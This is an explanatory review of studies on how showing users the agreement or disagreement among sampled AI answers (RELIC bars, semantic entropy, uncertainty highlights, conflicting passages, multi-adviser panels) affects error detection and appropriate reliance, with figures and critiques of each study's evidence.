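RELIC shows a small bar above each key word or phrase, with blue for samples that support it, orange for samples that contradict it, and empty space for samples that don't mention it. Clicking the bar opens a list of alternatives with the number of samples that support each one. When the user picks an alternative, RELIC displays the samples that contain it and highlights the relevant sentences. Users can also select text that RELIC hasn't marked and have it checked, or edit the answer and get new bars.

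One participant used RELIC to check a biography of Don Featherstone, who designed the pink plastic lawn flamingo. The bar above his birth year, 1936, was partly orange, and other samples gave years from 1920 to 1933. The participant kept 1936 because more than half of the samples supported it. The samples strongly supported Leominster, Massachusetts, as his birthplace, and only one gave Worcester. But the participant noticed that Worcester also appeared in the name of a school, became suspicious, and shortened the sentence to say only that Featherstone was born in Massachusetts.

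Featherstone was born in Worcester in 1936, so the most common answer had the right year but the wrong town. The bar alone would have encouraged the participant to accept Leominster, but reading the alternatives prevented the mistake. The same participant kept a statement that Featherstone had succeeded "after much trial and error" because it seemed plausible, although no other sample supported it.

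RELIC checks only the claims in the displayed answer. If nine of ten samples mentioned a drug's dangerous side effect but the displayed answer did not, no bar would show the omission.

### Semantic entropy

RELIC builds on semantic entropy, a measure that Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023. It describes how varied a model's answers to a question are as a whole. The system puts two samples in the same group if each entails the other, then calculates

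*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of samples in group *i*. Suppose ten samples fall into groups of six, three and one. Then

*H* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy calculated with natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all ten samples agreed and about 2.30 if all ten differed.

Entropy depends on how the minority answers are spread. If six samples agreed and the other four each gave a different answer, the largest group would still contain 60% of the samples, but the entropy would rise to 1.23. However, entropy describes the whole set of answers to a question, so it is the same whichever answer is on the screen. In the first example, it is 0.90 whether the user sees the answer that six samples gave or the one that a single sample gave. A user deciding whether to accept an answer also needs to know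 how many samples support it, which RELIC shows.

### How well agreement separates true claims from false ones

Researchers often score error detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen error as more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct item. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Cheng and colleagues tested agreement on 181 biographies by InstructGPT and 157 by ChatGPT, in which people had already labelled each claim as true or false. They drew 20 more samples for each biography.

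| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average support for true claims | 56% | 63% |
| Average support for false claims | 16% | 28% |
| AUROC | 0.856 | 0.764 |

Agreement was informative for both models, but less so for ChatGPT, whose samples supported its false claims more often. Low support was a weaker sign that a claim was false than high support was that it was true. Most false claims had little support, but so did many true ones, often because the other samples left them out. A user who deleted every poorly supported claim would lose a lot of correct information. For InstructGPT, three extra samples gave an AUROC above 0.80, and each further sample helped less.

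The researchers then examined the 10% of claims labelled false that had the most support. More than half of these 300 claims were true, and people had mislabelled them. The other 128 were real errors that the models had repeated across their answers. Some described the wrong person. Others had a wrong number, such as a birth year of 1977 for the actor Chadwick Boseman, who was born in 1976. Some were out of date, such as a footballer's former club. The models also sometimes gave a well-known place instead of the right one, such as Nashville as the birthplace of John Estes, who was born in the much smaller town of Ripley, Tennessee.

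### The user study

Ten people aged 25 to 54, all of whom had used language models before, tried RELIC after a demonstration. Their task was to check and correct InstructGPT's biography of Featherstone while thinking aloud. They then filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview.

Participants rated RELIC 5.7 out of 7 for ease of use and 5.9 for enjoyment, but only 4.6 for their confidence while using it. All ten considered the number of supporting samples the most important cue. They disagreed about what to do when most samples neither supported nor contradicted a claim. Some deleted such claims, but one was willing to keep minor details as long as nothing contradicted them. In the sculptor example, the first kind of user would count seven supporting samples out of ten, and the second would count seven out of the nine that gave a date.

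Every participant edited the text more than once. Several made doubtful claims vaguer, such as by changing 2007 to "2000s" when the samples contained different years in that decade. One participant said, "I felt comfortable when seeing all orange bars turn into blue." Rewriting a text until the bars turn blue is risky because it brings the text closer to the model's usual output. This removes the model's occasional mistakes but can introduce mistakes it makes repeatedly.

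The study shows that people will look at other samples if an interface makes it easy, even though all ten participants said they would never deliberately ask ChatGPT the same question several times to compare the responses. The study provides little evidence for Cheng and colleagues' other conclusion, that RELIC helps people verify text better. Nobody checked the same biography without RELIC, and the researchers didn't report how many errors participants fixed or how many correct claims they removed. Because the study used only one biography, the results could also depend on which parts of it were wrong.

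### Highlighting doubtful numbers in an AI search tool

A randomised experiment gives better evidence that people respond to marks inside an answer, although it used a different signal. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between two cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space relative to its length.

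Their first experiment showed that an AI search tool could easily mislead people. The 90 participants compared cars using either a tool based on GPT-3.5 or a traditional search engine. Those with the AI tool took about half as long. On four easy comparisons, both groups were right more than 90% of the time. On a fifth, where the AI tended to give the wrong cargo space, only 47% of its users chose the right car, compared with 93% of search engine users. Nobody who got a wrong answer asked again, and the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

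The second experiment asked 120 people to make three comparisons with an AI tool based on GPT-3. One group saw plain text. Another saw numbers highlighted in red if the model was unsure of them and in green if it was confident, and a third saw only the red highlights. The tool coloured a number red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less when writing it. For 47.2, for example, it used the probability of the "47".

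| Display | Chose the right car on the hard comparison |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% |
| Red and green highlights | 58% |
| Red highlights only | 53% |

Both improvements were statistically significant, and accuracy on the two easy comparisons was similar in all three groups. The highlights helped mainly by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people with highlights who first asked the AI to compare both cars, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question on the second comparison, where the AI was right, and 15 of 31 did so on the third, where it was usually wrong. In the plain-text group, 19 people started by asking the AI to compare both cars on both of these comparisons. All 19 followed the AI's answers, choosing the right car on the second comparison and the wrong one on the third, and only two of them asked a useful follow-up question on either.

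The highlights were unusually helpful in this experiment because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first question of the third comparison. The red marks therefore tended to fall on errors, and anyone who asked again got the correct figures. In ordinary use, red marks would also fall on many correct numbers, and asking again might produce the same mistake. Even in the experiment, more than 40% of people with highlights chose the wrong car, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two cars.

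For a single number, the model's probability and sample agreement measure much the same thing. If the model gives "47" a probability of 40%, about 40% of samples drawn at that point would contain it. For longer phrases, the two measures can differ a lot. A participant in Cheng and colleagues' study pointed out that a word may have a low probability just because the model could have written "football player" instead of "footballer". Probabilities take less computation, since the system needs only one answer, but companies don't always provide them. Spatharioti and colleagues had to use GPT-3 in their second experiment because GPT-3.5 didn't provide probabilities.

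Whether highlights help can also depend on the signal used to choose them. Spatharioti and colleagues cite a study of AI-written code by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which highlighting the parts a programmer was likely to edit worked better than highlighting the parts the model had given a low probability.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

A bar or highlight based on agreement cannot warn about a self-consistent error. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) take the model's answer at temperature zero and draw 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples mean the same thing, and an inconsistent error if even one sample differs.

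Taking more samples reduces the number of errors that look self-consistent. If a model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, three extra samples would all repeat it about half the time, while 15 would do so only 3.5% of the time. But if the model gives that wrong answer 99% of the time, 15 samples would still all repeat it 86% of the time.

Tan and colleagues measured both kinds of error in nine open models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Suppose a small model makes 30 inconsistent errors and 10 self-consistent errors on 100 questions, while a larger one makes 10 of each. The larger model makes fewer errors overall, but half of them are self-consistent, compared with a quarter of the smaller model's. Checking whether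 sampled answers agree would therefore miss a larger share of the larger model's errors.

The researchers then tested several detectors on four models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROC scores.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
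| A classifier that reads the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, with a second model's activity added | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was very good at finding inconsistent errors but useless for finding self-consistent ones. It often scored below 0.5 on self-consistent errors because samples of such an error all agree, while samples of a right answer sometimes vary. This made the wrong answers look more certain than the right ones. Asking the model to judge its own answer worked less well on inconsistent errors but was usually of some use on self-consistent ones, so a self-critique may catch a few errors that comparing samples misses.

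A second model helped because different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Llama could still fail on the other 90% by giving the wrong answer only some of the time, making a different mistake, or accepting an error that it would not have made itself.

Tan and colleagues had the second model read the first one's answer and trained a classifier on the second model's internal activity. Combining this signal with the first model's improved detection a little even when the second model had only 3 billion parameters, and a larger model from another family helped most. The detectors were less reliable on unfamiliar material. Classifiers trained on one set of questions and tested on the other scored 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent errors with one model and 0.79 to 0.88 with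 two.

Such a classifier produces only a score, so a user would learn that an answer is doubtful but not what to check. It also needs access to the second model's internal activity. Open models provide this access, so a product could have an open model read a closed model's answers.

### How much current models vary between tries

A display like RELIC would have little to show if current models almost always gave the same answer to a repeated question. In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first results of a project that asks leading chatbots the same questions every day. After ten weeks of testing, Full Fact's staff assessed repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to topics such as voter ID. Many answers were accurate, and clear failures of consistency appeared only in "a handful of cases".

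The chatbots also sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Some of these may be self-consistent errors. Answers from different days are not equivalent to samples drawn at the same moment, because a company may have updated its chatbot or new information may have appeared online in between.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured variation more directly in *Humanity's First Exam*. They asked 18 models each of 544 simple questions six times. Most questions were about images, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them. The table shows what their results imply for four tries at each question, counting refusals as failures.

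| Model | Failed a single try | Failed all four tries | Mixed results over four tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.2% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.2% | 14.6% | 24.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable model in the test, hardly varied. When it failed, three more tries would have included a right answer less than 10% of the time, compared with about 29% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 42% for the weaker GPT-6 Luna. These figures understate how often other samples would disagree with a wrong answer, because a model that fails four times may give four different wrong answers.

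Mixed results were still a strong warning. A user shown one of Claude Fable 5.2's four answers at random would have seen a wrong answer about half the time when the results were mixed and about 5% of the time when they were not. But most of the model's errors occurred when the results were not mixed.

These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had failed. But they show that a high average score can hide unreliable answers. Kelly and colleagues put similar questions in groups of four. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their average chance of getting all four questions in a group right on all of four tries each would be only 86%. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

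Changing the question slightly exposed failures that repeating it would not. In 61% to 85% of the groups where one of the best 12 models failed, it failed on just one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. Cheng and colleagues had suggested comparing answers to reworded prompts, and these results give some reason to try it. But Kelly and colleagues' variants often changed details of the picture or the task, and some had different correct answers. A display would need rewordings that keep the correct answer the same, and the experiment doesn't show how often those would reveal an error.

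## Giving readers two or three answers that conflict

RELIC marks disagreement inside one displayed answer. A simpler display puts two or three whole answers side by side and leaves the comparison to the reader. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 252 people. Conflicting answers made readers less willing to follow the AI, but there is little sign that readers got better at telling when it was wrong.

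### How repeated answers differ

Lee and colleagues first studied how a model's answers vary. In September 2023, they asked ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, 20 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They asked each question twice. After one answer they rephrased the question, and after the other they asked whether the answer was correct. They compared 60 pairs of answers and sorted the differences into five types. The answers generally gave the main point first and then supporting details.

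| Type | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Main answer | The answer and all its details | China or the United States as the large country that spends most on international tourism |
| Detail volume | One answer has more details | Only one adds that raising a chimpanzee as a human child is impractical and ethically doubtful |
| Detail content | The details are different but equally many | Coffee as an American morning ritual, or as a symbol of the American Revolution |
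| Detail expansion | One answer explains a shared detail further | Gluten-free products lack some nutrients, or also contain added sugar and fat |
| Paraphrasing | Only the wording | Two ways of stating that busy Americans want caffeine |

Paraphrasing was the most common type of difference between answers, so a reader who compares two long answers has to find any important conflict among many differences that don't matter.

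Newer research suggests that models still often give conflicting main answers when the wording of a question changes. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions without changing their meaning. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly, but models often got a question right in one wording and wrong in another, with the highest mismatch rate above 23%. They often answered at least one wording correctly, so a display of several answers would often include the right one, though the reader would still have to recognise it.

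### One question and 14 arrangements

For their main experiment, Lee and colleagues used the question of which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The answer is the United Kingdom, which only about 20% of people in a pilot study knew or guessed. The researchers asked ChatGPT repeatedly until they had one passage with the right answer and one that named Germany. They edited each into a single paragraph of at most 180 words and matched the details. For example, one passage stressed the role of British universities and research institutes, and the other stressed the role of German ones. The quality of the argument therefore gave readers little help in telling which answer was right. The researchers then had ChatGPT paraphrase the passages to make three versions of each.

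Each participant read one, two or three passages, in one of 14 arrangements. In the table, R stands for a right passage and W for a wrong one, and the letters follow the order the passages appeared on the screen.

| Passages | Consistent | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| One | R, W | |
| Two | RR, WW | RW, WR |
| Three | RRR, WWW | RRW, RWR, WRR, RWW, WRW, WWR |

Eighteen people read each arrangement. They first answered the question themselves and rated their confidence. Then they read the passages and answered three comprehension questions, without searching for information elsewhere. Finally, they rated the AI's capacity from 1 to 7.

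### Conflict made people follow the AI less

The researchers counted how many people changed their first answer to match the AI's. When three passages conflicted, the researchers treated the majority answer as the AI's.

| Passages | Began wrong and moved to the AI's right answer | Began right and moved to the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two that agreed | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 |
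| Three that agreed | 11 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| Three that conflicted | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

In the first three rows, 54 of 57 people adopted the AI's answer, including 14 of the 15 who had read only one passage. They adopted it equally often whether it was right or wrong. Of the 38 who began with the wrong answer, 36 switched to the right one, and of the 19 who began with the right answer, 18 switched to the wrong one (95% in both cases). These rates give a RAIR of 0.95 and an RSR of 0.05.

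When three passages conflicted, RAIR fell to 0.71 and RSR rose to 0.31. People kept more of their own answers, both right and wrong. They switched to the majority answer 71% of the time when it was right and 69% of the time when it was wrong, so there is no evidence here that they could tell right majorities from wrong ones. The groups were so small that the true difference could be about 25 points in either direction.

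People who read conflicting passages were clearly less likely to follow the AI than the full group who read consistent ones. But among people who read exactly three passages, 19 of 21 followed the AI when the passages agreed and 38 of 54 did when they conflicted, a difference that could be due to chance.

People who began with the right answer had some extra reason to resist a wrong majority, because one of the three passages always agreed with them. But 11 of these 16 people still switched to the majority's answer. Those who began with a wrong answer had a passage that agreed with them only if they had guessed Germany. Some participants reported choosing the passage that seemed more logical or more fluent, or that fitted what they already knew. Another was confident in Germany because two of the three passages named it.

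Apart from any social pressure it exerts, a majority of two to one is weak evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each passage is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of two right passages and one wrong one is 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and the chance of one right and two wrong is 3*p*(1 − *p*)². When the passages split, the chance that the majority is right is therefore

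3*p*²(1 − *p*) / (3*p*²(1 − *p*) + 3*p*(1 − *p*)²) = *p*.

If the AI is right 80% of the time, a two-to-one majority is also right 80% of the time, while three matching answers would be right about 98% of the time. In practice, splits are more common on questions the model finds hard, so the majority will usually be right less often than the model is overall. A split is therefore more useful to readers as a reason to check the answer than as a vote.

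### Lower trust and uncertain gains in comprehension

People who read conflicting passages rated the AI's capacity lower, whether they saw two passages or three. One wrote, "You can't trust it to give you a real answer." Others thought the AI's reasoning was sound even though its answers differed. Few of the explanations that Lee and colleagues quote show that participants understood why a model's answers vary. Some participants thought the AI had become confused, and others thought someone had programmed it with a database.

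Lee and colleagues also concluded that conflict improved comprehension, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Average comprehension scores were similar whether the passages agreed or conflicted, and the improvement appeared only in a regression, a statistical model meant to separate the effect of conflict from other influences.

One of those influences was the share of passages that were right. Passages conflict exactly when some are right and others are wrong, so a share of a third, half or two thirds already implies a conflict, and a model that includes both variables can't separate their effects. The analysis of readers who saw three passages included only whether the majority was right, which does allow the effects to be separated, and it found no significant effect of conflict on comprehension. The analysis of readers who saw two passages did find a significant effect, but with two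 passages a conflict and a tie are the same thing.

The scores also depend on both how well readers understood the passages and whether the passages contained the right answer. The first question was about the main answer, so someone who read only passages about Germany and answered "Germany" was wrong despite having understood them. Conflicting passages could raise scores on this question simply by including the right answer. The third question is a better test of understanding because it was about a detail that was the same in every passage. Conflict had no significant effect on scores for that question.

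### Whether two passages are better than three

Lee and colleagues resampled their participants' data to simulate AIs that were right between 50% and 98% of the time. At every level of accuracy, two passages improved comprehension compared with one, while three reduced it. The researchers suggest that a third passage gave people too much to read, so they skimmed or went with the majority. They recommend showing one answer if the AI is right more than 90% of the time, and two if it is less accurate.

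The simulation only weakly supports showing people conflicting answers. The benefit of two passages grew as the AI became more accurate, even though conflicts became rarer. If an AI is right 98% of the time and its answers are independent, both passages will be right in about 96% of pairs. The simulated comparison at that level therefore depends almost entirely on the 18 people who read two right passages and the 18 who read a single right one. A small difference between these groups could be luck, and repeatedly resampling the same people can't rule that out.

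The switching figures don't cover two conflicting passages either, because such a pair has no majority. So it is unclear whether the design Lee and colleagues recommend led people to rely on the AI more appropriately.

Everyone in Lee and colleagues' experiment answered the same question, so the results might differ for other topics or for passages with better clues. Participants also weren't allowed to search, so they could only decide which passage to believe. An ordinary reader who saw both Germany and the United Kingdom could look up the prizes, and prompting that check may be the main benefit of showing a conflict. In the car-comparison experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, highlights helped mainly because they prompted people to ask again. However, a reader in a hurry might not read the second answer at all.

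Lee and colleagues also propose a display they did not test. A system would draw many samples, group them by main answer, and show one passage for each of the two most common answers, along with the share of samples that gave that answer. Readers would compare only two passages but would also know whether the samples had split evenly or nine to one.

### Ten answers at once

In a preliminary study, *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability, and Anthropomorphization*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) looked at whether showing a larger set of answers changes how people see the AI itself. They suspected that a single reply in a chat window makes a model seem like a knowledgeable person, and that ten replies shown at once might remind people that it is a machine that draws its words partly at random.

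Nineteen people, nearly all graduate students, each considered one question three times. They saw a single answer from GPT-4, ten answers in plain text, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in the same colour. About half saw the single answer first. After each display, they filled in questionnaires on workload, trust in the AI and how human it seemed.

The display had no statistically significant effect on any of these. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Most participants also started with little tendency to see machines as human, which left little room for a reduction.

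The interviews suggest that people can interpret varying answers in opposite ways. After seeing different answers to a logic puzzle, one participant concluded that the AI "has no idea what it's talking about". Another, who had asked who invented the lightbulb, took differing answers as a sign that the AI knew a lot. One person dismissed the varied answers as "word salad", while another found them very lifelike. A third pointed out that a human would also phrase things differently if asked the same question ten times.

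Agreement could be just as persuasive. One participant would not even check Google if the AI always gave the same main answer. The study measured attitudes, so it can't show whether agreement led people to accept more wrong answers, but the logic puzzle shows the danger of relying on it. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest child in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The puzzle asks who has an elder brother, and the answer is Clarissa. In one set of ten answers from the study, eight began by naming Keira, but two of those eight contradicted themselves by going on to explain that Clarissa had an elder brother. A reader who counted only the opening sentences would have wrongly chosen Keira and missed the contradictions.

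### Contradictions inside a single answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied contradictions of this second kind in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight two-choice questions each, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. Participants could open the links but not search for themselves.

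The researchers chose surprising facts that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
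| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. If people kept accepting answers at these rates, sources alone would lead to more correct decisions than explanations alone when the AI was right less than about 75% of the time. With a more accurate AI, the persuasive effect of explanations would do more good than harm.

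Most participants, 189 of 308, never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time when they opened a source and 24% when they didn't. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may come from who clicked and when. After opening a source, they still accepted most of the wrong answers, although the sources were real and tended to be accurate.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, 83.3% when it was consistent, and about 73% when there was no explanation. Contradictions therefore removed the extra trust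 that an explanation creates, but reduced acceptance only slightly beyond that.

The contradictions occurred in the explanations for three particular questions and were not randomly assigned, so people might have found those wrong answers less believable even without the contradictions.

Kim and colleagues also did not directly count how many people noticed a contradiction. When asked why they had disagreed with Theta, 19 participants mentioned contradictory responses. Random assignment would have given about 140 people at least one contradictory explanation, so this is roughly one in seven. The true number was probably higher, because people who noticed a contradiction but accepted the answer anyway had no reason to mention it. Participants could also write a follow-up question for Theta, but they pointed out an inconsistency in an explanation in only 1.5% of the 200 questions the researchers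 analysed. The researchers had expected most people to be able to spot the contradictions, which were short and needed no special knowledge.

People used contradictions more when they could continue the conversation. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT told one of them that Tesla's first car came out in 2008, then changed the year to 2006. The participant asked three more rounds of questions, checked the facts one at a time and reached the right answer.

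Asking people to deliberately challenge ChatGPT had less effect. The same 16 people tried their questions again with follow-up prompts, which could include asking why the answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer as before in 44 of 47 cases. They corrected a mistake in the other three, but in two of those ChatGPT had given the right answer the second time.

### When right answers contradict themselves too

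None of the explanations for right answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment contained a contradiction, so the experiment could not show whether contradictions also make people reject right answers. In a follow-up, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 604 people questions from the same set and included contradictions in half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. One explanation correctly stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, then added that the government had banned all diving there.

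Participants agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the contradictory ones. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the drop was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. If it was the same for both, people would have rejected one extra right answer for every extra wrong one, and their overall accuracy would not have changed. They report in the main text that consistency affected accuracy, but in an appendix that it did not.

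If people react similarly to contradictions whether the answer is right or wrong, the benefit depends on how often models contradict themselves in each case. In Kim and colleagues' materials, three of 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions and none of the 12 for right answers did. This is encouraging, but the samples are very small. Even if 22% of explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, a set of 12 would have none about 5% of the time. The researchers also told the model which answer to defend, and a model may contradict itself more when told to defend a false claim than when it makes an ordinary mistake.

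People's beliefs about language models can also affect how they respond to conflicting answers. Before the questions, some of Chen and colleagues' participants watched a short video that presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. These participants accepted 57% of the contradictory answers, compared with 87% of the consistent ones. Videos that presented the models as tools or companions had no comparable effect.

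## Panels of AI advisers: unanimity and dissent

A reader who sees one model contradict itself may conclude that it is confused. Agreement between separate AI advisers might look more like agreement between experts, and disagreement more like an ordinary second opinion. Tsuchiya and Baba tested this with 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each made one of three kinds of prediction: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet their partner again.

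For each of 50 cases, participants read a short profile, made a prediction, read the AI advice and gave a final answer. In the main study, 260 participants had one, three or five advisers. The other 88 participants had three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational tone.

### Decision trees as advisers

The advisers were decision trees rather than language models. A decision tree is a simple program that reaches a prediction through a series of questions, such as whether the person is married. The researchers trained many trees on random parts of the same 500 cases and kept the 30 to 36 per task that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 test cases (70%). They drew each participant's advisers at random from these trees. GPT-4o explained each prediction in plain language, using the three features that had most influenced the prediction.

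Like repeated samples from a language model, the trees differed partly by chance, were equally accurate on average and came with equally fluent explanations. But repeated samples can all contain the same error, whereas each tree had learned something slightly different, so the trees are closer to a panel of models with overlapping training data. They still shared many errors. The published agreement rates imply that three trees were unanimous in roughly half to two thirds of cases, compared with 37% if their errors had been independent.

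### Three advisers or five

On the income task, average accuracy was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, median accuracy rose from 64% to 68%. Both improvements were statistically significant, but the number of advisers had no significant effect on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

The gain from three advisers could come from people following the majority rather than judging the advice better. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 78% of the time. Shared errors shrink this benefit and limit what a fourth and fifth adviser can add. More advice also takes more effort to read. Participants with five advisers had to go through 250 explanations in a session of about 50 minutes and pick out the features each one mentioned.

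Extra language models may add even less. If *n* forecasts have equally large errors with correlation *ρ*, their average is as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasts. With the correlation of 0.77 between models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, three forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and so are five. With a correlation of 0.2, which is typical of people, three are worth 2.1 and five are worth 2.8. A product that shows five such models would give users more to read and a more impressive consensus, but hardly any more information.

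Showing more answers from the same model has a similar limit. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two candidate answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. This made them much more accurate when the model was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. They adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

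### What a lone dissent changed

When advisers disagreed, Tsuchiya and Baba counted the majority's answer as the AI's advice. The table shows how people with three advisers responded when that advice contradicted their first answer.

| Task | Panel | Adopted right advice (RAIR) | Kept a right answer against wrong advice (RSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 21% |
| Income | One dissent | 46% | 60% |
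| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending | One dissent | 31% | 75% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 32% |
| Dating | One dissent | 37% | 65% |

On every task, people were more likely to keep a right answer but less likely to correct a wrong one when the panel was split. On the income task, they switched to a unanimous panel's answer 90% of the time when it was right and 79% when it was wrong. With one dissent, these figures fell to 46% and 40%, so people were much less willing to switch but no better at telling when they should.

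This is because, on a question with two possible answers, a participant who disagrees with the majority must agree with the dissenting adviser. The dissenter therefore supports a mistaken first answer just as it supports a right one. Quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) likewise tended to keep a wrong answer when one of two AIs confirmed it.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the majority is right when it contradicts the user. Suppose the majority contradicts users 100 times and is right in 50 of those cases. At the income task's rates, users would end up with about 56 right answers if the panels were unanimous and 53 if each had one dissent. If the majority were right in 70 cases, the totals would be 69 and 50. A dissent would lead to more right answers only if the majority were right less than about 47% of the time. In the experiment, people who initially disagreed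 with the advice on this task ended up right 57% of the time with unanimous panels and 51% with split ones.

### Larger majorities and closer splits

With five advisers, the panel could also split four to one or three to two. The next table combines all panel sizes and shows how often people who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer.

| Advisers for and against | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
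|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 3–0 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| A single adviser | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

The more evenly the advisers split, the less people followed the majority. This isn't quite how they would respond if they treated each adviser as an independent vote. If each is right with probability *p* and both answers are equally likely beforehand, a majority that leads by *d* votes is right with probability

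*p*ᵈ / (*p*ᵈ + (1 − *p*)ᵈ).

If independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, a majority with a three-vote lead is right 93% of the time, whether the split is 3–0 or 4–1. A majority with a one-vote lead is right 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser. Yet people followed 4–1 majorities less than 3–0 ones, and followed narrow majorities less than they followed a single adviser. Some of this caution was probably sensible, because splits are more common on hard cases.

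On all three tasks, people's final answers were significantly more accurate than their first ones after a 4–1 split, but not after a 3–2 split. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of significant improvement after 3–2 splits to confusion and information overload. Participants became less confident after these splits on two tasks, and some mentioned confusion. But a 3–2 majority is also weak evidence, so people had little to gain from it even if they understood it.

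There is only limited evidence that a lone dissent among five advisers protects people from errors. People switched answers significantly less often with 4–1 panels than with unanimous ones on the reoffending and dating tasks, but not on the income task. On the income task, people kept a right answer against a wrong majority 20% of the time when the panel was unanimous, 51% when it split 4–1 and 68% when it split 3–2. Only the difference between unanimous and 3–2 panels was statistically significant, and the other tasks showed no significant differences in how often people kept right answers.

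### Separating agreement from easier cases

Tsuchiya and Baba randomly assigned people to panel sizes, but whether the advice was unanimous or split depended on whether the trees agreed on that case. On the income task, participants were more confident in their first answers before they saw unanimous advice (3.90 out of 6) than before they saw split advice (3.47), so the unanimous cases probably looked easier.

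The cases might explain part of the difference. When three trees are all wrong, the profile is often misleading, like that of a well-educated manager who earns little. A participant who guessed right might have switched to the wrong answer even without seeing three advisers agree. Such cases were also rare. Each tree was wrong on only 15 of the 50 cases, so the 21% and 60% are based on few decisions per person.

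*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* avoided this problem. Its 240 participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. The model judged each car from its photographs alone, from its specifications alone, and from both together. All participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time both when the separate verdicts agreed and when they disagreed.

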